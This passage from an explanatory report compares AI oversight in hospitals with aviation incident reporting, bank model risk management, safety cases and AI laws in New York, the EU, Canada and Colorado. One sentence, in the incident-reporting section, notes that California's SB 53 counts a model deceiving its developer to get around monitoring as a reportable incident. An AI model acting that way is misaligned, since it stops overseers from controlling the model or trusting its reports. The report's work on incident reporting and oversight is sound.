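| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in one year. But at one hospital in five, the survey respondent did not know whether anyone had tested the models for bias, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

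About half of the hospitals responded to the survey, which did not measure how thorough their tests were. A hospital could answer "yes" after a study like the one at Michigan or after a brief review of the vendor's report. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 American health care leaders in May and June 2026. Of those who had bought AI tools from outside companies, 92% said they evaluated them, but some meant checking that the tool fitted into staff routines and others meant tracking accuracy and bias over time. Only 44% had a dedicated place to test them. The sample is small, but it suggests that some hospitals behind the high percentages in the hospital survey did only light checks.

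Two-thirds of the hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, and in three-quarters of them more than one group was responsible. Several groups can catch more faults than one, but each may assume that another is checking, which is a reason to name one owner for each tool.

The workload of these committees is growing quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to write notes from recordings of appointments. Hospitals with any AI used it for about nine of the 16 purposes the survey listed. A committee would need its own research staff to study each use as closely as Michigan studied its sepsis tool.

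Staff may also not know the rules. In a March 2026 survey of 355 American doctors and nurses, only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Some of the others probably worked at places with a policy they had never seen, but a policy will not prompt nurses to report a faulty summary if they do not know it exists.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for them to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends at launch, but the review does not establish this, because researchers often finish writing before routine use begins, and a hospital may monitor a tool without publishing anything about it. The finding is consistent with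 the survey. Many hospitals say that they monitor their models, but few have published evidence of how clinicians' observations lead to changes.

### Contracts, money and small hospitals

Hospitals can do only the checks that their contracts allow. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists terms to settle at purchase, including access to data, the vendor's policy on updates, the ability to audit the system and who is responsible after harm. For a sepsis alert, the contract would give the hospital the right to export every score with its time and version, notice before an update, and a period to run the new version without showing its alerts to staff. The hospital should also ask which definition of sepsis the developer used, since a model trained on one definition can appear to perform poorly when tested against another.

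A hospital has little bargaining power over a tool that comes with its record system. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record supplier. A dissatisfied hospital can switch off the sepsis alert, but it is unlikely to replace its whole record system over it. Groups of hospitals that negotiate together, or publish their test results, can put more pressure on a supplier. Outside tests of the first sepsis model made its weaknesses public, and the second version addressed several of them.

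Money is the most common obstacle. Of the 27 leaders in the TechTarget report, 11 named a lack of resources, budget, time or talent as a main difficulty in carrying out their AI plans. Much of the cost of monitoring is fixed, because a hospital with 25 beds needs the same data connections as one with 1,000, and it also needs someone able to analyse the results.

In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to test their models locally. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that the technology gap can become a gap in care. That depends on whether the tools work, since a hospital that could not afford the first sepsis model also avoided its many false alarms.

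Small hospitals can share the cost of monitoring by letting a larger partner analyse their data. Emory's six hospitals together recorded 1,880 sepsis cases in two months, enough for precise estimates. But a sepsis alert can fail at one hospital without this showing in the combined figure, so each hospital still needs its own checks, such as the share of patients flagged each week. A hospital with five sepsis cases a month cannot measure precisely what share of them the alert catches, but one doctor can read all five charts and see whether it came in time to help.

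## What can AI oversight take from aviation, banking and safety engineering?

A doctor who reads five sepsis charts may find that an alert came too late, but doctors at other hospitals with the same alert will not know unless someone tells them. US airlines had this problem in 1974, and several writers on AI want to copy their solution. Banks have long checked models, and engineers who build dangerous machinery have developed ways to argue that it is safe.

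### Reporting near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too soon and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

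The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted people to report such mistakes, but it could also punish them, so few would have trusted it with their reports. It asked NASA to collect the reports instead, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

If a pilot mishears a number and climbs to the wrong altitude, she can report it to NASA, where two analysts read the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and they may phone her with questions. Staff then remove everything that identifies her, send her a dated slip and destroy the original report. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though it cannot order a fix. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport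 agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that crews might not see in bad weather.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but in return for her report it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets certain conditions. She must have broken the rule inadvertently, without committing a crime, having an accident or showing that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years, and she must have filed the report within ten days. The slip proves that she filed in time, even after NASA has destroyed its record of who she is.

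NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), a paper on AI in finance, credits the reporting system with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades, but NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". NASA is right to be cautious, because the system was already more than 20 years old when that fall began, and aircraft, warning equipment and training improved over the same period.

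Hospitals copied the idea with less success. England's National Health Service set up a national reporting system in 2003 and collected over four million reports, more than three times as many as NASA had at the time. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that long-term studies still found little evidence that care had become safer. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* describes similarly weak evidence in American hospitals, where few doctors take part. Collecting many reports is therefore not enough. NASA's advantage may be that experts read each report and send the lesson to someone who can act on it.

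### Keeping investigation apart from punishment

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It sends recommendations to the FAA and others, but it cannot fine anyone or change the rules. Keeping the investigator separate from the regulator matters because the FAA's own rules may have helped cause the crash. American law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and crews to cooperate. Victims can still sue using other evidence.

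*Beyond Training* (2026) endorses Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the European Union's AI Act in the same way, by separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigators. Australia's experience with Robodebt is an argument for having such a body ready, as aviation does, so that investigations don't have to wait for a political scandal. The Royal Commission into Robodebt began its work almost three years after the scheme ended.

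### What AI has instead

AI's main collections of incidents are public databases built from news reports. The engineer Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. Contributors submit reports, and editors group them into numbered incidents. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 added in the previous three months (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared the two databases.

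These totals don't show how often AI causes harm. The OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a story that journalists return to months later can count as several incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI can raise the count by itself, while individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, finds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Editors try to compensate, and the AI Incident Database (2026) reports that one recent batch of entries came partly from searches of Balkan and south-eastern European news.

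Some harms never become news because they develop gradually, with no single event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that its sources favour sudden, alarming events. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never appear in them.

News reports also reveal little about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how the AI Incident Database used public information to attribute a chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias", a broad technical category. A NASA analyst reviewing an aviation incident can phone someone who was there. To learn why an AI agent deleted a patient's appointment, an investigator would need its instructions, its permissions and a log of its actions, which the developer and deployer hold.

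Official channels are newer and narrower. Article 73 of the AI Act requires a *serious incident*, such as serious harm to someone's health, to be reported within 15 days, or within ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the two laws' definitions of an incident and found that the European one leaves out near misses. Under a rule like that, United would not have had to report its crew's escape in 1974. California's definition does cover one kind of warning sign, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

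| Channel | Who reports | What it leaves out | Who can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others | Whatever nobody chooses to report | Airlines, airports, regulators and the public |
| AI Incident Database | Contributors, mostly from news reports | Unpublicised events and detailed causes | Anyone who searches it |
| AI Act | Companies, to the authorities | Near misses | Mainly the authorities |
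| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Ordinary AI tools and most near misses | Mainly the state |
| A company's own channel | Its staff and users | Failures at other companies | The company |

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss reporting system for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Automatic monitoring cannot fill the gap by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

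*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives a legal reason why companies share so little. A candid account of how a product hurt someone would help that person's lawyers, and courts can order a company to hand it over. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction while about 2,000 similar suits were pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. He advises governments to begin by collecting reports of security incidents, which they already know how to do. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and seek a path to federal reporting.

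McGregor's advice to companies may make individual products safer, but it does not get companies to share what they learn. Aviation had the same problem before the Dulles crash, when United's pilots knew about the danger and TWA's did not. The advice could also make it harder for injured people to prove their case. The public gives up less under the FAA's bargain with pilots, which waives a fine or a suspension but leaves passengers free to sue.

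The same bargain would therefore do little for an AI company, which mainly fears lawsuits, but it suits individuals better. A nurse who followed a wrong alert, or a caseworker who approved a flag without reading the file, has a personal reason to stay silent, and an employer or professional regulator could promise not to punish an honest report. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends such protected channels and a routine for turning reports into new tests and instructions for staff. A neutral body could run these channels for many organisations at once, as NASA does for airlines.

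### How banks check their models

Banks use models to estimate which borrowers will default and how much the bank could lose in a bad week. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The guidance warned about decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". The practices it promoted are called *model risk management*.

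A bank starts with a *model inventory*, a list of every model it is using or developing, with enough detail to judge the risks. The inventory lets the bank see connections it would miss by looking at one model at a time. For example, if ten models all assume that house prices will rise, a fall in prices will make all ten wrong at once.

The next step is *validation*, ideally by people who did not build the model. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they ask whether its design makes sense, compare its past predictions with what borrowers did, and keep checking as the economy changes. They also have to examine models bought from vendors, who may refuse to share the code or data.

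Validation is useless if the bank ignores it, so the regulators ask for *effective challenge*, which means that reviewers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get the model changed. Amsterdam's Participation Council, the committee of benefit recipients that opposed the city's welfare model, was independent but lacked the standing to get the model changed.

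Many banks organise this work into *three lines of defence*. The unit that builds or uses the model is the first line and answers for its risks. A separate risk department, which includes the validators, is the second. Internal auditors are the third. They check that the other two are doing their jobs, but they do not validate the models again.

No experiment has compared banks that manage model risk with banks that do not, and formal controls can fail. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank's own investigation found that a new model of the portfolio's risk relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of the average the modeller had intended, which probably halved the volatility the model measured. The bank's reviewers had approved the model, and may have overlooked visible flaws because its users wanted a quick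 decision.

### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps the inventory, validation and effective challenge, but is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the organisation chart, so a bank need not have three lines of defence.

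The guidance covers other AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for whatever it excludes. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to work out the hardest questions themselves. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

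In October, Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that regulators were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, especially generative AI and agents. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners should consider what a system can do and how much harm it could cause before they consider how sophisticated it is. An agent that can start a customer's payment may be riskier than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. Under the framework, a single validation may not be enough when updates or new instructions can change a system's behaviour. The framework creates no new requirements,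 and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that its language is mostly about what banks "may" or "could" do.

The inventory is the easiest part to copy elsewhere. The public registers that list Amsterdam's Smart Check and the British benefits model are already partial inventories, and an inventory would help hospitals that do not know whether anyone has tested their models for bias.

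But the banks' definition of a model is too narrow for governments. The 2026 guidance leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. An inventory based on that definition could easily have omitted Robodebt's income formula.

The guidance also defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses a little profit and never learns of the mistake, because it can't see whether the applicant would have repaid. An overseer who copied the banks' methods would also need to count the harm to the applicant, and sometimes approve a few borderline applications at random to find the model's mistakes.

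### Looking for hazards before they cause harm

Safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system in its setting, so they start from a particular use. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists still read every scan but read the most urgent ones first.

In a common method of *hazard analysis*, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through each step of a process with a list of prompts such as "none", "late", "more" and "wrong". For "none", the team might consider the tool crashing and a scan dropping out of the queue. For "more", it might consider the tool marking so many scans as urgent that the order is no longer useful, and for "wrong", the tool putting an urgent scan near the back. The team needs to include people who know the work, because a radiographer may think of failures that a programmer would not.

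Engineers then use a *fault tree* to work backwards from a harm to the combinations of events that could produce it. Say the hospital takes 200 X-rays a day, four of them urgent, and normally reads all 200 within four hours. On one day in 50, it is so busy that the last quarter of the queue waits longer. A harmful delay requires both a busy day and an urgent X-ray in the last quarter of the queue.

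The hospital has 1,460 urgent scans a year, about 29 of them on bad days. If radiologists read scans in order of arrival, a quarter of the 29, or about seven, wait too long. If the tool puts only 10% of urgent scans in the last quarter of the queue, about three wait too long.

That calculation assumes that the tool works as well on bad days as on good ones. When the hospital is full, staff may X-ray more patients in bed with portable machines, which produce poorer images. If the tool tends to score poor images low, and so puts 30% of urgent scans in the last quarter of the queue on those days, about nine urgent scans wait too long, which is worse than having no tool. A test that pooled scans from the whole year would barely show the problem, because 98% of days are normal.

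### Writing a safety case

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Burr and Leslie describe six steps for building one. The writer states the goal, defines its terms, chooses a line of argument, states what that argument relies on, works it out in detail and attaches the evidence. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, using a notation that the University of York developed in the 1990s.

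For the X-ray tool, the main claim could be that sorting scans with the current version at this hospital does not increase the number of urgent patients who wait over four hours, compared with reading scans in order of arrival, and causes no new harm. The argument is that this claim is true if four smaller claims are true. A *defeater* is a fact that would undermine one of the smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
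|---|---|---|
| The tool puts fewer than a quarter of urgent scans in the last quarter of the queue, even on bad days | A silent trial on the hospital's own scans, with portable X-rays counted separately | Too few urgent portable scans to measure; a new X-ray machine |
| Bad days are no more common than before | Records of waiting times | Managers cut staff because the tool seems to make up for them |
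| Radiologists read low-ranked scans as carefully as the others | Colleagues reread a sample without seeing the ranking | Radiologists gradually come to trust the ranking |
| Staff will notice if the tool gets worse, and can return to order of arrival | Monthly counts, a named owner and a practice run | An update changes the tool between counts |

A safety case makes it easy to see which evidence is missing. The tool's overall accuracy would support only part of the first row, and the other three rows concern the hospital. The case is valid only while its assumptions hold, so the hospital should recheck the first row when it gets a new X-ray machine.

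Safety cases have an uneven record. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, but the industry changed in so many other ways that nobody can isolate their effect. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

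The main objection to safety cases is that someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The developer, who knows the system best, also wants to sell it. A well-written case can then make a weak conclusion look solid.

One counterweight is a separate red team that looks for weaknesses and writes the case that the system is dangerous. For the X-ray tool, the red team might search for portable scans that the tool ranked too low. The developer would then have to answer specific examples, not just general doubts. Burr and Leslie point out that writing an argument down lets outsiders see its gaps, whereas they can do little with an unexplained assurance that a product is safe.

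These replies work only if the red team has access to the system and somebody with authority reads both its case and the developer's. Otherwise, the developer can publish its own case and ignore the red team's. Effective challenge in banking addresses the same weakness, but JPMorgan's loss shows that reviewers can meet every formal requirement and still back down.

### Upstream and downstream

Safety engineers and AI developers can use the word "safety" for different work, and *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) compares the two kinds. In *upstream* safety, practitioners try to align a general-purpose model's abilities and behaviour with human values, often before anyone knows what customers will use it for. *Downstream* safety practitioners trace how a failure could lead to harm in a particular application.

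If the hospital's X-ray tool is a small model trained only to rank scans, nearly all the safety work is downstream. If the hospital builds the tool on a general-purpose model, upstream tests can also help. They might show that the model tends to invent details in poor images, which the hospital should add to its list of hazards. But a test showing that the model refuses requests for help with weapons would not support any of the claims in the table.

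Information also has to flow back from the hospital, because only the hospital will see the tool fail on portable scans. Some frontier model developers now write safety cases too, but a safety case for a model cannot cover a hospital's staffing or X-ray machines.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

Each of these devices grew up under conditions that AI meets only in places.

| Condition | Why it matters | Where AI has it |
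|---|---|---|
| Frequent, comparable events | Two crews made the same mistake at Dulles, so one report could have warned the other | One product at many sites, such as a sepsis alert; rarely across different products |
| Agreed measures of failure | Banks can check predictions against defaults, and pilots know what a wrong altitude is | Tasks with a clear answer, such as finding a bleed on a scan; not the choice of a fairness measure |
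| A regulator able to punish | Pilots value the FAA's leniency because it could otherwise suspend them | Doctors, banks and makers of medical devices; only recently, and for few events, developers of frontier models |

AI incidents are numerous but have little in common. McGregor lists a camera that read a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a teenager's suicide and fake faces that fooled a bank's identity check. A lesson from one would hardly help the engineers responsible for the others. Incident reporting is therefore more promising when it covers a single kind of tool.

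Banking's methods depend most on agreed outcomes. A city could easily adopt the inventory and the independent reviewers for its welfare model, but the reviewers could not tell it whether a wasted investigation is worse than a missed problem.

Safety cases depend less on frequent accidents, since engineers use them for nuclear plants, where serious accidents are rare. But those engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times and calculate how their failures might combine. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the ways an agent might misread an instruction, so a safety case for an agent has to rely more on limits outside the model, such as the agent's permissions.

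Hospital AI tools come closest to meeting all three conditions. Hundreds of hospitals run the same products, their staff can often find out later what was wrong with a patient, and doctors and nurses already answer to professional regulators. A neutral body that collected near-miss reports from these hospitals would need each report to include the product, version and threshold. It would also need enough clinicians and engineers to read the reports, or it could end up like the English system, with millions of reports and little evidence of safer care.

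## Do laws and outside audits make oversight happen?

Pilots report their mistakes partly because the aviation regulator could otherwise suspend them. Lawmakers have begun to put similar pressure on organisations that use AI systems to hire people, lend to them or assess their claims for benefits. New York City requires employers to publish a number about each hiring tool. The European Union and Canada require organisations to follow a process that starts before launch and continues while the system is in use. Colorado passed a law requiring such a process but repealed it before it took effect.

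### One ratio for each hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

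The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 300 women (20%) and 90 of 300 men (30%). The impact ratio for women is 20 / 30 = 0.67. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied with it and may keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

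The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job; even a lottery would score about 1.0. The ratio can also make a tool that accepts most applicants look fairer than it is. If a tool accepts 80% of women and 98% of men, the ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the tool rejects women ten times as often as men.

Employers that use the same vendor's tool may also pool their data for the audit. In a hypothetical group of ten employers with equal numbers of applicants, nine select 30% of both women and men, and the tenth selects 15% of women and 30% of men. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5 at the tenth employer but 28.5 / 30 = 0.95 in the pooled data.

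The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, found that the published audits omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. An auditor who finds a low ratio may be unable to explain it, because the vendor usually holds the model and its training data, and the law binds only the employer.

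### What employers did

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a CV 30% each, the law applies. If it gives the interview 41%, the score 40% and the CV 19%, the law probably does not apply, although the model is the same. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and do not have to tell anyone. Of the 26 that answered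 the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell an employer that breaks the law from one that has nothing to report, *null compliance*.

The reports that employers did publish were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The researchers also know of one employer that removed a report with low ratios from its website, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

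An employer with a bad result could lose more money by publishing it than by hiding it. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. If the city catches one violator in ten, the expected fine is at most about $55,000 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.5 could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more.

New York City has caught few violators of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city handled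 complaints inconsistently and rarely looked for violations itself, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Better administration may not be enough. *Null Compliance* notes that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Enforcement therefore depends on complaints from job seekers, who rarely know that a tool has scored them.

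Governments also have trouble keeping track of their own AI tools. City & State (2023) reported that the state comptroller found New York City's agencies using AI without "an effective AI governance framework". City & State (2026) reported that a state audit in August 2026 found the city relying on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. In 2025, the comptroller had found that the state's own agencies also lacked an effective framework.

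The law created a market for audits and made some information about hiring tools public. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. That protects New Yorkers from a possibly biased tool but doesn't improve the tool.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI in use apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets benefits, as well as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. If a company sells a city a model that scores benefit applications, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer, and each has duties.

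Under the amended AI Act, the company must run a risk management process "throughout the entire lifecycle" of the system, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke. It must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and revise its analysis as data from use come in. The company must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance before selling it. It must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and build in automatic logging. It needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, handling data and reporting incidents, with someone responsible for each.

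This process therefore also requires numbers, but the company chooses them. This lets a sepsis alert and a benefits model have different standards, as they should, but it also lets a company pass by choosing an easy threshold.

The duty is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. If the city demands three years of bank statements from everyone the model flags, the resulting hardship is largely outside the provider's duty.

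The city's duties as deployer partly fill that gap. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the city to monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it uses the system, and have competent people with the authority to oversee it. If the city has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. These rules give one organisation the information, duty and power to act, which were split between the department and the ombudsman in Robodebt.

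Before first using the model, the city must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this must describe:

- how, how often and for how long the city will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what the city will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

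The city sends the results to the national authority but does not need its approval. Most private employers do not have to do this assessment, because it applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance.

After the sale, the company must follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs. The European Commission was going to require a standard template for this plan, but a 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

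### When the rules start and who checks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which grew out of a proposal the Commission made in November 2025, postponed the rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for safety components of products now start on 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation are that technical standards were late and some countries were slow to set up their authorities.

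Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor may keep selling new copies of an old system as long as the design stays the same. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption spares companies the cost of redoing old work, but it does not account for drift. A private employer could buy an unchanged hiring tool in 2028 and use it for years while the mix of applicants changes, and the tool could get much worse without triggering the rules. Retraining the tool to fix the problem might count as a significant change and make the rules apply, which would give the vendor a reason not to fix it.

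For most listed uses, the provider examines its own documents and verifies that its own quality system meets the requirements, as SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) describes. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can currently need an outside assessor. Products follow the approval procedure for their own sector, so many medical devices get an outside check.

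National authorities can investigate afterwards. The EU's AI Office handles certain systems instead, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. Its officials may enter a company's offices, copy its records and question its staff. They may also order access to the system and fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so a welfare agency may face smaller fines than a bank.

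The Act also has a better way than New York's law of deciding who is covered. A provider whose system serves a listed use may decide that the system poses no significant risk, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the reasons. The provider may still be wrong, but it leaves a record that someone can challenge.

The Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so nobody knows whether they work. The Act gives regulators much stronger powers than New York's law does. Whether regulators use those powers will depend on staff and money, and New York's experience shows how much can go wrong with both.

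### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal agencies to assess their automated decision systems since 2020. Before launching a system, an agency answers about 100 questions. Some concern risk, such as whether a decision is hard to reverse, how long its effects last and what personal data the system uses. Others concern precautions, such as whether the agency has consulted outsiders or will keep a record of each decision.

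The answers to the risk questions earn points, and the raw score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. If the agency earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, the raw score is reduced by 15%. The result determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Effect on people | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little, brief and easy to reverse | Only the basic duties, such as publishing the assessment |
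| II | 26–50% | Moderate and likely reversible | Review by an independent expert |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision, and the head of the agency must approve the system |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A second expert review, and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

This is a good way to make oversight proportionate to the stakes, but the discount for precautions can remove the requirement for a human decision-maker. Suppose a benefits tool has a raw score of 55%, which puts it at Level III. With enough precautions, its score falls to 55% × 0.85 = 46.75%, which is Level II, and the agency may let the system decide without a person. The precautions may justify that, but the agency scores them itself.

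Agencies must publish the assessment and update it when the system's function or scope changes. The directive also covers systems that follow fixed rules, so it would cover a formula like Robodebt's. That formula probably falls outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition leaves out software that only applies rules written by people.

When the researcher Joanna Redden counted 303 automated tools across the Canadian government in 2024, agencies had published fewer than 20 assessments. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since many of the tools do not help make decisions about people and some are older than the rule. But the public could not tell which assessments were missing for a legitimate reason, which is much the same problem as in New York. In late 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems, which gives outsiders a better list to check against. Nobody appears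 to have measured whether the assessments lead to better systems.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive American state law on high-risk AI systems. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It would also have required deployers to manage risks, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

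The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement during the case. LawFuel reports that the legislature then passed a narrower replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect.

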